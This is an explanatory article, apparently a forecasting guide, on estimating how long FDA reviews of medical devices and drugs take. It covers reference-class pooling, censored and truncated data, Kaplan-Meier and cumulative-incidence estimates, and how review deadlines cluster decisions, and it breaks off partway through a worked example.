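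The specialty medians give a rough value for k. They vary more than chance would explain, and after subtracting the variation due to chance, the true medians seem to have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the log scale. That makes k about 0.65² / 0.2², or roughly 10.

Now take an AI device going to the clinical chemistry panel. If log times are roughly symmetrical, the log of the median can stand in for the average log time:

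1. The small class has n = 8 and a median of 285 days, so m(small) = ln 285 = 5.65.
2. The larger class, all 952 AI devices, has a median of 135 days, so m(large) = ln 135 = 4.91.
3. The weight is w = 8 / (8 + 10) = 0.44.
4. The pooled value is 0.44 × 5.65 + 0.56 × 4.91 = 5.24, which converts back to about 188 days.

Any k from 7 to 13 would be just as defensible, and the median falls from 201 to 180 days as k rises across that range. Whether to pool at all matters more. With the same spread of 0.65, the chance that a successful application clears review within 180 days is 24% using clinical chemistry alone, 67% using all AI devices, and 47% after pooling.

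Pooling also makes a forecast change less with each new case. Adding UpDoc's 85 days to the eight earlier devices would lower the clinical chemistry figure from 285 days to about 249, but the pooled figure would fall only from 188 to about 181.

The formula doesn't remove the reference class problem, because the forecaster still has to choose the larger class. Three quarters of all AI devices are in radiology, so the full set seems a poor comparison for an insulin app. The 229 devices outside radiology have a typical time of about 172 days, based on an average of the specialty medians on the log scale, weighted by number of devices. Pooling towards 172 days instead of 135 gives a forecast of 215 days. That seems the better choice for a device outside radiology, though a forecaster who knows that the application is a 510(k) should go somewhat lower.

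### A language-model device with no predicate

Comparable past cases are hardest to find for products unlike anything the FDA has authorised. An example would be software that uses a general-purpose language model to write medical advice for patients, where no existing device can serve as its predicate.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses such a model. UpDoc (2026) announced on 25 June that its app was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. But after the FDA published its August discussion paper on generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

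The FDA's documents on UpDoc explain most of the conflict. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" that talks with patients and a separate clinical service. The app computes insulin instructions from a treatment plan the doctor sets, and any later changes under the company's change control plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The summary never mentions a language model. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm handles the dosing. The FDA may not regard such a device as generative, or the spokesperson may have overlooked it.

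In either case, UpDoc is not a precedent for the hypothetical product. It had a predicate, an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav that patients use by keypad, and the company did no clinical testing. There is no public record up to early December 2026 of the FDA authorising a device that had no predicate and uses a language model to compose its medical advice.

UpDoc shows that new technology doesn't always need a new regulatory route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* notes that many people had assumed such a product would need a De Novo or PMA. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggests that it qualified for a 510(k) because its use was narrow and the dosing logic was fixed. The predicate doesn't have to be an AI device. Of the 141 distinct predicates that Almarie and colleagues traced for 2024 clearances, 50 were not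 AI devices. Before accepting that a product has no predicate, a forecaster should ask whether the company could narrow the product enough to have one.

If it can't, a forecaster can start with the De Novo classes, assuming the risk is moderate. With k = 10 again, pooling the 23 AI De Novos (264 days) towards De Novos of all kinds (309 days) gives 277 days. Pooling the nine from 2024 (372 days) towards the same figure gives 337 days. A median of about 310 days, roughly midway between the two results, is reasonable.

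The spread should be wider than in past De Novos, because what the FDA will ask for is unsettled. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is not guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency will expect. Some ideas in the paper could lengthen reviews and others could shorten them. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the sample testing it has relied on. New kinds of test usually mean more questions and longer holds. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency has also proposed letting developers of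 foundation models file confidential information about them directly with it, which would help device makers who can't see inside the model they use. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy.

Review times for past AI De Novos have a standard deviation of about 0.66 on the log scale. Raising it to 0.8 is a judgement, but it gives a sensible range. Half of successful reviews would take between about 180 and 530 days, and 58% would finish within a year. The two AI De Novos that the FDA granted in the second quarter of 2026 took 328 and 485 days. Only 28 of 50 De Novo decisions on requests received in fiscal 2025 were grants, so the chance of permission within a year of filing is closer to one in three.

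The forecast also depends on competitors. MedTech Dive lists several generative products with breakthrough designations, including software from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that drafts X-ray reports. If one of them gets De Novo authorization first, a similar product could use it as a predicate and take the faster 510(k) route.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a usable predicate exists by the time the company files. The chance that a successful application receives permission within 180 days is about 67% for a 510(k) and 25% for a De Novo. The combined chance is 0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 25%, or about 38%.

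### Adjusting for what is known about the product

A reference class leaves out much of what a forecaster may know. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued for statistical formulas over expert judgement, acknowledged this with a well-known example. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that a submission is a Special 510(k), or that the company has publicly said it has not yet answered the FDA's questions, should not ignore that fact in favour of the 134-day median.

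Most product knowledge is much weaker evidence than a broken leg. A forecaster might hear that the company has an experienced regulatory team, or that its trial results are excellent, and shorten the forecast by some weeks. But such changes can add errors. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies, comparing the forecasts produced by statistical software with those staff had adjusted by hand. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, presumably because staff had a solid reason for them, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments, the optimistic direction for sales, helped much less often than downward ones. Regulatory reviews differ from sales, but applicants have similar reasons for optimism.

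An adjustment to a forecast reduces the average squared error only if the true average difference is more than half the size of the adjustment. Suppose a forecaster takes 40 days off every forecast for a company with an experienced team. If such companies finish 30 days sooner than their class on average, the adjustment reduces the error. If they finish only 15 days sooner, it increases the error, even though its direction is right. Taking off 20 days would reduce the error in both cases, which is a good argument for making a smaller adjustment than the evidence seems to call for.

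Past cases can sometimes test an adjustment, such as predicting faster clearance for American companies because they know the agency better. In 2024 the median time was 172 days for American companies and 151 for foreign ones, a difference well within chance. Adjusting for nationality in either direction would only add noise.

Making several adjustments can also count the same delay twice. For example, neurology is part of the reason children's devices look slow, so adjustments for neurology and for young patients would overlap in a forecast for a children's brain-scan device. A regression on product features can separate such effects if there are enough cases. Otherwise, it is safer to adjust only for the feature with the best evidence. The forecaster can also keep the unadjusted forecasts and, after a few dozen decisions, check whether they were closer than the adjusted ones.

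## Pending, refused and withdrawn applications

The median of 134 days for AI 510(k)s covers only applications that the FDA cleared. A company about to file can't know whether its application will be cleared. The FDA may refuse it, the company may withdraw it, or it may still be pending when the data are collected. Ignoring these cases makes reviews look quicker, and clearance more certain, than they are.

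### Why the newest reviews look so fast

The FDA's quarterly tables give these figures for 510(k)s, with data to 30 June 2026:

| Fiscal year of receipt | Accepted | Still pending | Average total days so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,684 | 0 | 141 |
| 2024 | 3,462 | 3 | 144 |
| 2025 | 3,867 | 98 | 141 |
| 2026 | 2,454 | 1,450 | 87 |

The 2026 average in the last column leaves out the 59% of that year's applications that were still pending, so the drop of almost two months doesn't show that reviews became faster. Statisticians call the pending cases right-censored. If an application has been under review for 150 days when the data end, its full review time is more than 150 days, but nobody knows how much more.

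The missing reviews are mostly the slow ones. An application that arrived on 1 April 2026 could enter the average only if its review ended by 30 June, within 90 days. For an application that arrived on 1 October 2025, the first day of the fiscal year, the limit was 272 days. In the 2025 cohort, a fifth of decisions took more than 237 days. A review that long could appear in the 2026 row only if the application arrived by 5 November 2025.

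The 2026 average is 55 days below the 2025 average, and 46 of those days come from a drop in applicant days, when the review is on hold. The 2026 average already includes companies that had few questions to answer, but it leaves out many that are still preparing their answers.

A fairer comparison uses cohorts of the same age. On 30 June 2025, the 2025 cohort was as young as the 2026 cohort is in the table above. The FDA's tables from that day put its average at 85 days, and the average then rose as slower reviews finished. The middle row here comes from the FDA's tables of 30 September 2025:

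| 2025 cohort, data up to | Accepted | Still pending | Average total days | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 2,450 | 1,332 | 85 | 1.2% |
| 30 September 2025 | 3,476 | 1,509 | 105 | 2.2% |
| 30 June 2026 | 3,867 | 98 | 141 | 4.2% |

At the same age, the 2026 cohort's average is two days higher than the 2025 cohort's. The FDA had also decided fewer of the 2026 applications, 964 compared with 1,077 for 2025, out of almost the same number accepted. If anything, this hints at slower reviews, but more of the 2026 applications may have arrived late in the nine months.

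Refusals also come late, so a young cohort makes the FDA look more lenient than it is. By 30 June 2026, the agency had refused only 1.3% of the 2026 applications it had decided. The 2025 cohort's refusal rate was similar at the same age and later rose, as the 2026 rate probably will.

News coverage has repeated this kind of early figure. MedTech Dive reported, as a sign of progress, that the FDA had taken 115 days to clear 510(k)s received in fiscal 2024, against a goal of 124. Once the cohort was nearly complete, the FDA's official average was 139 days.

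The FDA waits until 99% of a cohort is complete before it calculates the official average, but it publishes plain averages in its quarterly tables without waiting. A forecaster who wants to know how long reviews take should therefore use the 2025 cohort, which is nearly complete. The 2026 cohort is mainly useful for spotting a change, by comparing it with the 2025 cohort when that was the same age.

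### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

Forecasters who have a date for each application can use the pending cases without waiting for them to finish. The usual method estimates the survival function, S(t), the probability that an application has still not been cleared after t days. The name comes from medical studies, where the event being studied is often death. If every application is eventually cleared, the probability of clearance by day t is 1 − S(t).

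Suppose a forecaster has ten past applications. The FDA cleared six of them, after 50, 80, 90, 140, 180 and 240 days. The other four are still pending, and have waited 70, 100, 160 and 270 days so far. The Kaplan–Meier estimate goes through the clearances in order. On each day with a clearance, it takes the share of applications still under review that did not get cleared that day, and multiplies these shares together:

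S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every clearance day up to t

Here n is the number of applications under review just before that day, and d is the number the FDA cleared on it.

| Day | Under review just before | Share not cleared that day | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.68 |
| 140 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.54 |
| 180 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.36 |
| 240 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.18 |

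The number of applications under review falls from ten to eight between days 50 and 80 because the FDA cleared one and another has been waiting only 70 days. The latter therefore counts in the calculation for day 50 but not for day 80.

S(150) is 0.54, so the chance of clearance within 150 days is 46%. The median is 180 days, the first day on which S(t) is at or below 0.5. Two common shortcuts give much more optimistic answers:

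| What the forecaster does with the pending cases | Cleared within 150 days | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Uses them in a Kaplan–Meier estimate | 46% | 180 days |
| Drops them | 67% | 90 days |
| Counts them as cleared on the day the data end | 60% | 100 days |

Dropping the four pending applications leaves six, of which four took less than 150 days. Counting the pending applications as cleared treats one that has waited 70 days so far as a completed 70-day review. Counting all four pending applications as failures gives a 40% clearance rate at 150 days, even though two of them have been pending for less than 150 days.

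Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of the 46% is about 17 percentage points by Greenwood's formula. The later part of the curve is even less certain because only two applications were under review just before day 240, and the data provide no information after day 270. The 90th percentile can't be estimated because S(t) never falls to 0.10.

The method also assumes that a pending application has the same prospects as others that have waited equally long. Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis* calls this non-informative censoring. The assumption is often reasonable for regulatory reviews when the data end on a fixed date, since an application may be pending only because the company filed recently. But it fails if recent applications differ from older ones, for instance because the FDA has started asking for more evidence. A forecast based on the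 older applications would then be too optimistic for the newer ones.

According to Columbia Public Health, no test can determine whether the assumption holds, but an analyst can calculate best and worst cases. For the FDA's 2025 cohort, these are close together. The FDA will have cleared 83.6% of the applications it accepted if none of the 98 pending ones are cleared, and 86.2% if all of them are. For the 2026 cohort, the range is 39% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful.

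The FDA's quarterly tables give totals rather than the waiting time of each pending application, so outsiders can't compute a Kaplan–Meier estimate from them. A company can compute one from records of its own filings, as can a consultancy with many clients.

### What a list of successes leaves out

The FDA's public list of AI devices contains only successful applications. This is a more serious gap than the one in the agency's quarterly tables, which at least show that 1,450 applications from fiscal 2026 were pending. Data like the list, which include a case only if its event has already happened, are called right-truncated.

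For the ten invented applications, such a list would have six entries and omit the other four. A forecaster could not compute a Kaplan–Meier estimate from it, because the number of applications under review on each day would be unknown. The chance of clearance would also be unknown, because a list with 95 entries could come from 100 applications or from 200.

Truncation can also distort review times. Alshahrani's copy of the list has decisions up to 29 June 2026, so an AI device whose maker filed on 1 March 2026 could be on it only if the review took 120 days or less. Every March 2026 filing on the list therefore took less time than the historical median of 134 days for AI 510(k)s. Someone who looks up the filing dates and groups devices by month will see reviews appear to speed up towards the end, even if typical review times haven't changed.

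Recent counts of authorisations can also be incomplete, because the FDA adds some devices to its list late. Alshahrani found 181 authorisations in the first half of 2026, against 176 in the first half of 2025. That is growth of 3%, after 43% for the whole of 2025. Alshahrani calls the 2026 count provisional, and late additions may explain some of the apparent slowdown.

The longest 510(k) review that Zapotoczny and colleagues found for an AI device took 722 days. A list that runs to June 2026 should therefore include nearly all the successful applications filed before mid-2024, so forecasters can use their review times to estimate how long successful applications take.

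For more recent filings, forecasters can correct for the missing cases by assuming that the pattern of review times has stayed the same. In an invented example, a list of cleared devices running to the end of June has 20 whose makers filed in early January, and 12 of those (60%) were cleared within 90 days. The list also has 15 devices from filings in early April, which have had only 90 days. If the same pattern holds, the April filings should produce about 15 / 0.6, or 25, clearances by day 180. This method estimates how many clearances are still to come, but not how many applications will fail.

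Many studies group devices by year of decision, which mostly avoids the artificial speed-up at the end of the data. A smaller bias remains if filings are growing. A 400-day review that ended in December 2025 began in late 2024, when there were fewer filings. Alshahrani estimates that AI authorisations grew by 35% a year from 2016 to 2025. If filings grew at the same rate, there were 22% fewer of them 300 days earlier, so 400-day reviews are underrepresented by 22% compared with 100-day ones. With the spread of review times typical of AI 510(k)s, this lowers the average review time by roughly ten days.

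The probability of clearance has to come from another source, such as data from the FDA's radiology office. The office accepted 476 of the 510(k)s it received in fiscal 2023 and cleared 438 of them, or 92%. About 71% of cleared AI radiology devices took 180 days or less, an estimate based on their median of 127 days and the spread around it. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 65% chance that an accepted application is cleared within 180 days. Using the office's slower fiscal 2025 reviews instead gives about 60%. Both figures assume that AI software is cleared as often as the office's other imaging products, which no public data can confirm.

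### The FDA's 95% and the applicant's 84%

Refusals and withdrawals are competing outcomes, which means that they end an application and prevent its approval. They differ from pending cases because there is nothing left to wait for. The FDA's fiscal 2023 cohort is the most useful one for studying them, because all of its 3,684 accepted applications have ended:

| Outcome | Applications | Share of those accepted |
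|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 3,108 | 84.4% |
| Refused | 148 | 4.0% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 225 | 6.1% |
| Deleted by the FDA for lack of a complete response | 194 | 5.3% |
| Closed in some other way | 9 | 0.2% |

The FDA reports a clearance rate of 95.45% for this cohort. It divides the 3,108 clearances by the 3,256 applications it cleared or refused, leaving out the 428 that ended in another way. This fairly measures how often the agency's decisions are favourable. But a company whose application has just been accepted has an 84% chance of clearance, and its chance of not being cleared is more than three times as high as it would be at the reported rate.

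The clearance rate is a little lower still as a share of all applications filed. The FDA received 3,857 applications in fiscal 2023, of which 173 were never accepted. It cleared 3,108, or 81% of the total.

The reported rate can even put offices in the wrong order:

| Fiscal 2023 510(k)s | Accepted | Cleared | Refused | Withdrawn or deleted | Reported clearance rate | Cleared as a share of accepted |
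|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 476 | 438 | 7 | 30 | 98.4% | 92.0% |
| Cardiovascular | 365 | 308 | 23 | 34 | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| In vitro diagnostics | 271 | 211 | 9 | 51 | 95.9% | 77.9% |

Diagnostic tests did worse than cardiovascular devices, despite having a better reported rate, because companies withdrew or failed to complete nearly a fifth of the applications for diagnostics. The tables don't list the companies' reasons. Some may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, in which case a low refusal rate partly reflects applicants giving up early.

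The FDA counts withdrawals and deletions as decisions for De Novo requests but not for 510(k) submissions. It reports that it granted 45% of fiscal 2023 De Novo requests, or 37 of 83. The 510(k) formula would have given 67%, or 37 of 55. The 45% should therefore be compared with the 510(k) figure of 84%, not the 95%.

### Cumulative incidence

A forecast needs the chance of clearance by a particular date, not just in the end. The cumulative incidence of clearance is the probability that the FDA has cleared an application by day t, given that it might also refuse the application or the company might withdraw it. An application can add to this probability on a given day only if it is still pending by then. The formula adds up, over every clearance day up to t:

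(chance of still being pending just before that day) × (number cleared that day) / (number under review just before)

An application is "pending" here until it is cleared, refused or withdrawn. The formula differs in this way from Kaplan–Meier, which tracks only clearance.

In a variant of the example with ten invented applications, companies withdrew two of the four unfinished ones, on days 70 and 160. The other two are still pending after 100 and 270 days.

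| Day | What happened | Under review just before | Chance of still being pending just before | Chance of clearance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Cleared | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 70 | Withdrawn | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 80 | Cleared | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 90 | Cleared | 7 | 70% | 30% |
| 100 | Data end for one case | 6 | 60% | 30% |
| 140 | Cleared | 5 | 60% | 42% |
| 160 | Withdrawn | 4 | 48% | 42% |
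| 180 | Cleared | 3 | 36% | 54% |
| 240 | Cleared | 2 | 24% | 66% |

On day 140, for example, an application has a 60% chance of still being pending, and the FDA clears one of the five under review. This adds 60% / 5, or 12 percentage points, to the chance of clearance. By day 240, an application has a 66% chance of having been cleared, a 22% chance of having been withdrawn, and a 12% chance of still being pending.

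If the forecaster treats the two withdrawals as censored, the calculation is the same as in the earlier Kaplan–Meier table. It gives an 82% chance of clearance by day 240, which is 16 points too high. The error is smaller early on, when few companies have withdrawn. For day 150, the estimate is 46% when it should be 42%.

Treating a withdrawal as censored assumes that the application could later be cleared, like those still under review. Suppose companies withdraw nine of ten applications in the first month, and the FDA clears the tenth on day 100. The correct chance of clearance by day 100 is 10%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate with withdrawals censored is 100%, because the only application under review that day was cleared.

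Censoring withdrawn applications makes a forecast of clearance too high, even if companies withdrew for reasons unrelated to their devices, such as running out of money, because a company can run out of money during the next review too. When withdrawals are unrelated to the devices, censoring does give a good estimate of the chance of clearance if no company withdrew, which could help someone studying how strict the FDA's standards are.

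### What a long wait implies

Unsuccessful applications tend to take longer than successful ones, partly because the FDA normally gives a company 180 days to answer its questions before deleting an application. A long-pending application is therefore less likely to be cleared than a new one.

The FDA's tables from June 2025 and June 2026 show how much worse. On 30 June 2025, 75 applications from the fiscal 2024 cohort were still pending, at least nine months after the companies had filed them. One more joined the accepted total over the following year, and three were still pending at the end of it. The other 73 ended as follows:

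- The FDA cleared 40.
- It refused 9.
- Companies withdrew 6.
- The FDA deleted 18.

Only 55% of these old applications succeeded, compared with 84% of all those accepted in fiscal 2023. The sample is small, with a standard error of about six points, but the gap is much too large to be chance. Giving an application that has waited nine months the same 84% chance as one the FDA has just accepted would be a mistake, and giving it 95% would be a worse one.

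The fiscal 2025 cohort had 98 applications pending on 30 June 2026. If they succeed at the same 55% rate, the FDA will clear 54 more and will have cleared about 85% of the cohort's accepted applications. That share is well inside the range from 83.6% to 86.2% and in line with the two earlier years.

### When a withdrawn product comes back

One objection to counting withdrawals as failures is that the product may return. A company can withdraw a 510(k), run the study reviewers wanted, and file again under a new number. A refusal may not be final either. Alshahrani notes that until 2012 a company had to have a 510(k) refused before it could ask for a De Novo classification, so for a new type of device the refusal was part of the route to market.

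The 84% figure is the chance that a particular application succeeds. The chance that a product eventually gets clearance must be higher, but the size of the difference is unknown because the FDA's tables don't link a new application to an earlier one for the same product. Some of the 3,684 applications from fiscal 2023 were probably second attempts.

A forecaster can state explicitly what share of failed products will be resubmitted and what share of those will clear. Suppose that half are resubmitted and 80% of those succeed. Then 40% (0.5 × 0.8) of the 15.6% that failed the first time would clear later. This adds about six percentage points, raising a product's chance of eventual clearance from 84% to about 91%. If every failed product were resubmitted once, again with an 84% chance, the total would be about 98%.

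But these extra successes come late. If a company withdraws on day 150, spends six months on new tests and then has a 140-day review, clearance comes about 470 days after the first filing. Returning products therefore hardly affect a forecast of clearance within a year, but they might add most of those six points to a forecast for the next three years.

The fact that some withdrawn products return therefore doesn't justify treating withdrawals as censored. The 82% in the ten-application example would be right only if a withdrawn product lost no time and had the same prospects as the applications still under review. A better forecast uses cumulative incidence for the first application, then accounts for the chance that a withdrawn product returns, the delay before it does and the length of the second review.

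Drug applications at the FDA need this second stage more often, because a complete response letter usually delays approval rather than ending the application. The competing outcome in a drug forecast is that the company abandons the application, which may happen months after the letter or without any announcement.

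## How a review deadline changes the chance of a decision

A 510(k) that has been pending for nine months is less likely to be cleared than a new one. The wait also changes the likely decision date, by an amount that depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which the regulator decides pending applications.

### The hazard, and what waiting implies

In daily data, the hazard h(t) is the share of applications pending at the start of day t that the regulator decides that day. If 50 applications are pending at the start of day 100 and the FDA decides two of them that day, the hazard is 4%.

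The survival function S(t) comes from multiplying the daily chances of no decision, as in the Kaplan–Meier estimate, except that here refusals count as decisions too:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In continuous time, S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from day zero to day t. Someone who has already waited s days needs only the part of the curve after s:

chance of a decision by day t, given none by day s = 1 − S(t) / S(s)

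Statisticians often assume that the hazard follows a simple formula. Three common choices are:

- A constant hazard, with S(t) = exp(−λt).
- A Weibull distribution, with S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k). The hazard rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.
- A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of review times follow a bell curve. The hazard rises at first and later falls.

Suppose the median review takes 140 days under each formula, with k = 2 for the Weibull and a standard deviation of 0.65 on the log scale for the log-normal. The chance of a decision in the next 30 days is then:

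| Days already waited | Constant | Weibull | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 90 | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| 180 | 14% | 34% | 24% |
| 360 | 14% | 55% | 21% |

With a constant hazard, the median remaining time is 140 days, however long the review has already taken. With this Weibull, the median remaining time keeps falling even after a decision is overdue. With the log-normal, a long wait eventually suggests that the case is difficult. All three formulas have the same typical review time, so a forecaster can't use it to choose between them.

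### Most 510(k) decisions come in six days

None of these formulas can describe a review with a deadline. Among 510(k)s received in fiscal 2025, the 40th percentile of time to decision was 85 FDA days, so at most 40% of decisions came before day 85. But 98.6% came by day 90, the FDA's goal, so at least 58% came on days 85 to 90.

The percentiles in the FDA's quarterly tables give approximate hazards for the applications that got a decision:

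| FDA days | Undecided at the start | Share of those decided in the period | Average hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–57 | 100% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 58–85 | 80% | 25% | 1% |
| 86–88 | 60% | 33% | 13% |
| 89–90 | 40% | 97% | 82% |

A log-normal curve that matches the 20th and 80th percentiles, 57 and 90 days, puts the median at 72 days, but the real median was between 85 and 88. The curve also leaves 20% of applications undecided after day 90, when the true figure was 1.4%. A Weibull curve that matches the same percentiles does little better, with a median of 74 days and the same 20% undecided after day 90. A curve with a constant hazard can't match both percentiles.

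The hazard, or daily chance of a decision, falls sharply after the deadline. The FDA decided 46 applications after day 90, taking 128 FDA days on average, or about 38 days past the deadline. Dividing the 46 decisions by the total days these applications spent past the deadline gives a hazard of 2.7% a day. The true figure is lower, because another 24 applications were past 90 FDA days and still pending. The FDA has less reason to hurry once it has missed its goal, but late applications are probably also harder to decide, and the two causes can't be separated using the tables.

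Other FDA goals have the same effect. The first substantive contact on a 510(k) is due by day 60, and at least 57% of these contacts came on days 57 to 60. For high-risk devices the contact is due by day 90, and more than three quarters came on days 86 to 90. There may be a smaller cluster of decisions at day 30, when decisions on Special 510(k)s are due. In the young fiscal 2026 cohort, where quick reviews are overrepresented, the 20th percentile of time to decision is exactly 30 FDA days.

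The distribution of total time is much smoother, because total time includes applicant days. A log-normal curve that matches the 20th and 80th percentiles of total time, 60 and 237 days, predicts 97 days for the 40th percentile and 147 for the 60th, close to the actual 102 and 153. A log-normal is therefore adequate for a forecast made at filing, when nobody knows how long the company will take to answer questions, but it is a poor choice once the forecaster knows how many FDA days remain.

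### Carpenter's studies of drug deadlines

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues studied how deadlines changed the timing of drug approvals. For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no binding deadline for reviewing new drugs. The 1992 user-fee law set goals of 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, and the agency risked losing the fees if it missed them. The goal for standard drugs fell in stages to ten months, starting with those submitted in October 1997.

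Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, set out the method. They used a Cox model, a regression in which the underlying hazard can take any shape and each factor multiplies it:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying hazard at each point in the review. The x's include the size of the FDA's drug-review staff, the year of submission and a separate indicator for each month of the review under each deadline. The monthly indicators are used to check whether approvals cluster before a deadline. For standard drugs submitted before 1993, the researchers found no jump at the tenth or twelfth month. Under the ten-month goal, they reported a hazard twelve times as high in the two months before the deadline as just after it.

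In 2012, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, applied the model to 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, of which 484 were priority drugs. They also controlled for the 50 largest companies. Their hazard ratios around each deadline were:

| Month of review | Priority drugs, 6-month goal | Standard drugs, 12-month goal | Standard drugs, 10-month goal |
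|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the deadline month | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One before | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Deadline month | 17.5 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| One after | 11.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Two after | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Three after | 9.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

The ratio peaks in the deadline month under all three goals, but the drop afterwards is less consistent. Under the ten-month goal, the ratio only halved in the following month, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the twelvefold drop from 2007 is an unreliable basis for a forecast. The FDA phased in the ten-month goal over five years, which may have made the drop less distinct.

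A Cox model compares a drug only with others at the same point in their reviews, so 17.5 means that approval in month six was 17.5 times as likely as in month six before the deadlines existed. The authors' ratio for priority drugs in that month before 1992 is 0.057, or 1 divided by 17.5, and the other months match in the same way. By these figures, the deadline multiplied the hazard by a factor eight times as large in month six as in month four, which is different from the authors' description of the sixth-month hazard as eight times the fourth-month one. A forecaster who wants the chance of approval in a given month should calculate it directly from recent reviews.

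Approvals rise again three months after each deadline. This is probably because major amendments can extend a deadline by three months, and decisions would cluster around the extended date as they do around the original one.

Both studies of timing used only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Carpenter and colleagues left out unapproved drugs partly because the FDA doesn't consistently publish data on them, and partly because the agency has different incentives when it refuses a drug, since a refusal just before the deadline sends the work back to the company and poses less risk to the agency's reputation. A complete response letter also meets the FDA's goal, just as an approval does. The studies therefore show when approvals come, but not how likely the FDA is to approve a drug on its goal date.

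### The dispute over safety

Carpenter's best-known claim is that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. He published it with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with other approved drugs, counting later withdrawals and "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. According to Harvard News Office's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, Carpenter concluded that more flexible deadlines and steady growth in the FDA's resources might improve safety.

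The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if it had doubts about safety (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

Carpenter corrected the data that July and kept the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

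| | Drugs approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety problems, March version | 14% | 3% |
| Serious safety problems, July version | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, but said many were missing from the FDA's records too. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The difference between the percentages is larger than chance would usually produce, but with so few cases, a few errors can change the result a lot.

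The 2012 article re-examined the question using 337 drugs, controlling for the disease, the company's experience, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the year. For drugs approved in the two months before the deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Both results were statistically significant but imprecise, with 95% ranges, calculated from the standard errors, of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved in those two months also had more safety alerts.

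The most persuasive comparison, in the 2007 paper, is between standard drugs approved in months 11 and 12 of review under two different deadlines. Those months fell just before the deadline when it was 12 months, and just after it when it was ten. If hurrying causes problems, drugs approved in those months should have had more of them under the 12-month deadline, and they did in nine of ten tests. Drugs approved in those months before 1992 showed no such pattern. Other things also changed between the two deadline periods, as the authors acknowledged.

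Carpenter and colleagues pointed to a possible mechanism in a 2003 government survey, in which FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult outside advisers and finish drug labels. The researchers also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, argued that the 2012 article left out obvious confounding factors and that its data contained clear errors. After they corrected the data and added controls, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Given how few drugs had serious problems, that is a good reason to regard the safety effect as unproven.

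The dispute matters little for forecasting approval dates, because the FDA's criticism was about safety. An agency deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, even said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date. That seems inconsistent with the 2008 study, in which only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) were near-deadline approvals. The difference may arise partly because Carpenter's team counted from a drug's first submission, so an approval on the goal date of a second review cycle would look very late.

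### Updating a forecast for a pending device

The radiology office's fiscal 2025 figures show how to update on time already waited. If an application arrived on 1 March and has no decision by 1 July, it has waited 122 days, the 40th percentile of total time. The other 60% of decisions are still to come:

1. By day 166 (14 August), another 20% of all decisions arrive. The chance of a decision by then is 20 / 60, or one in three.
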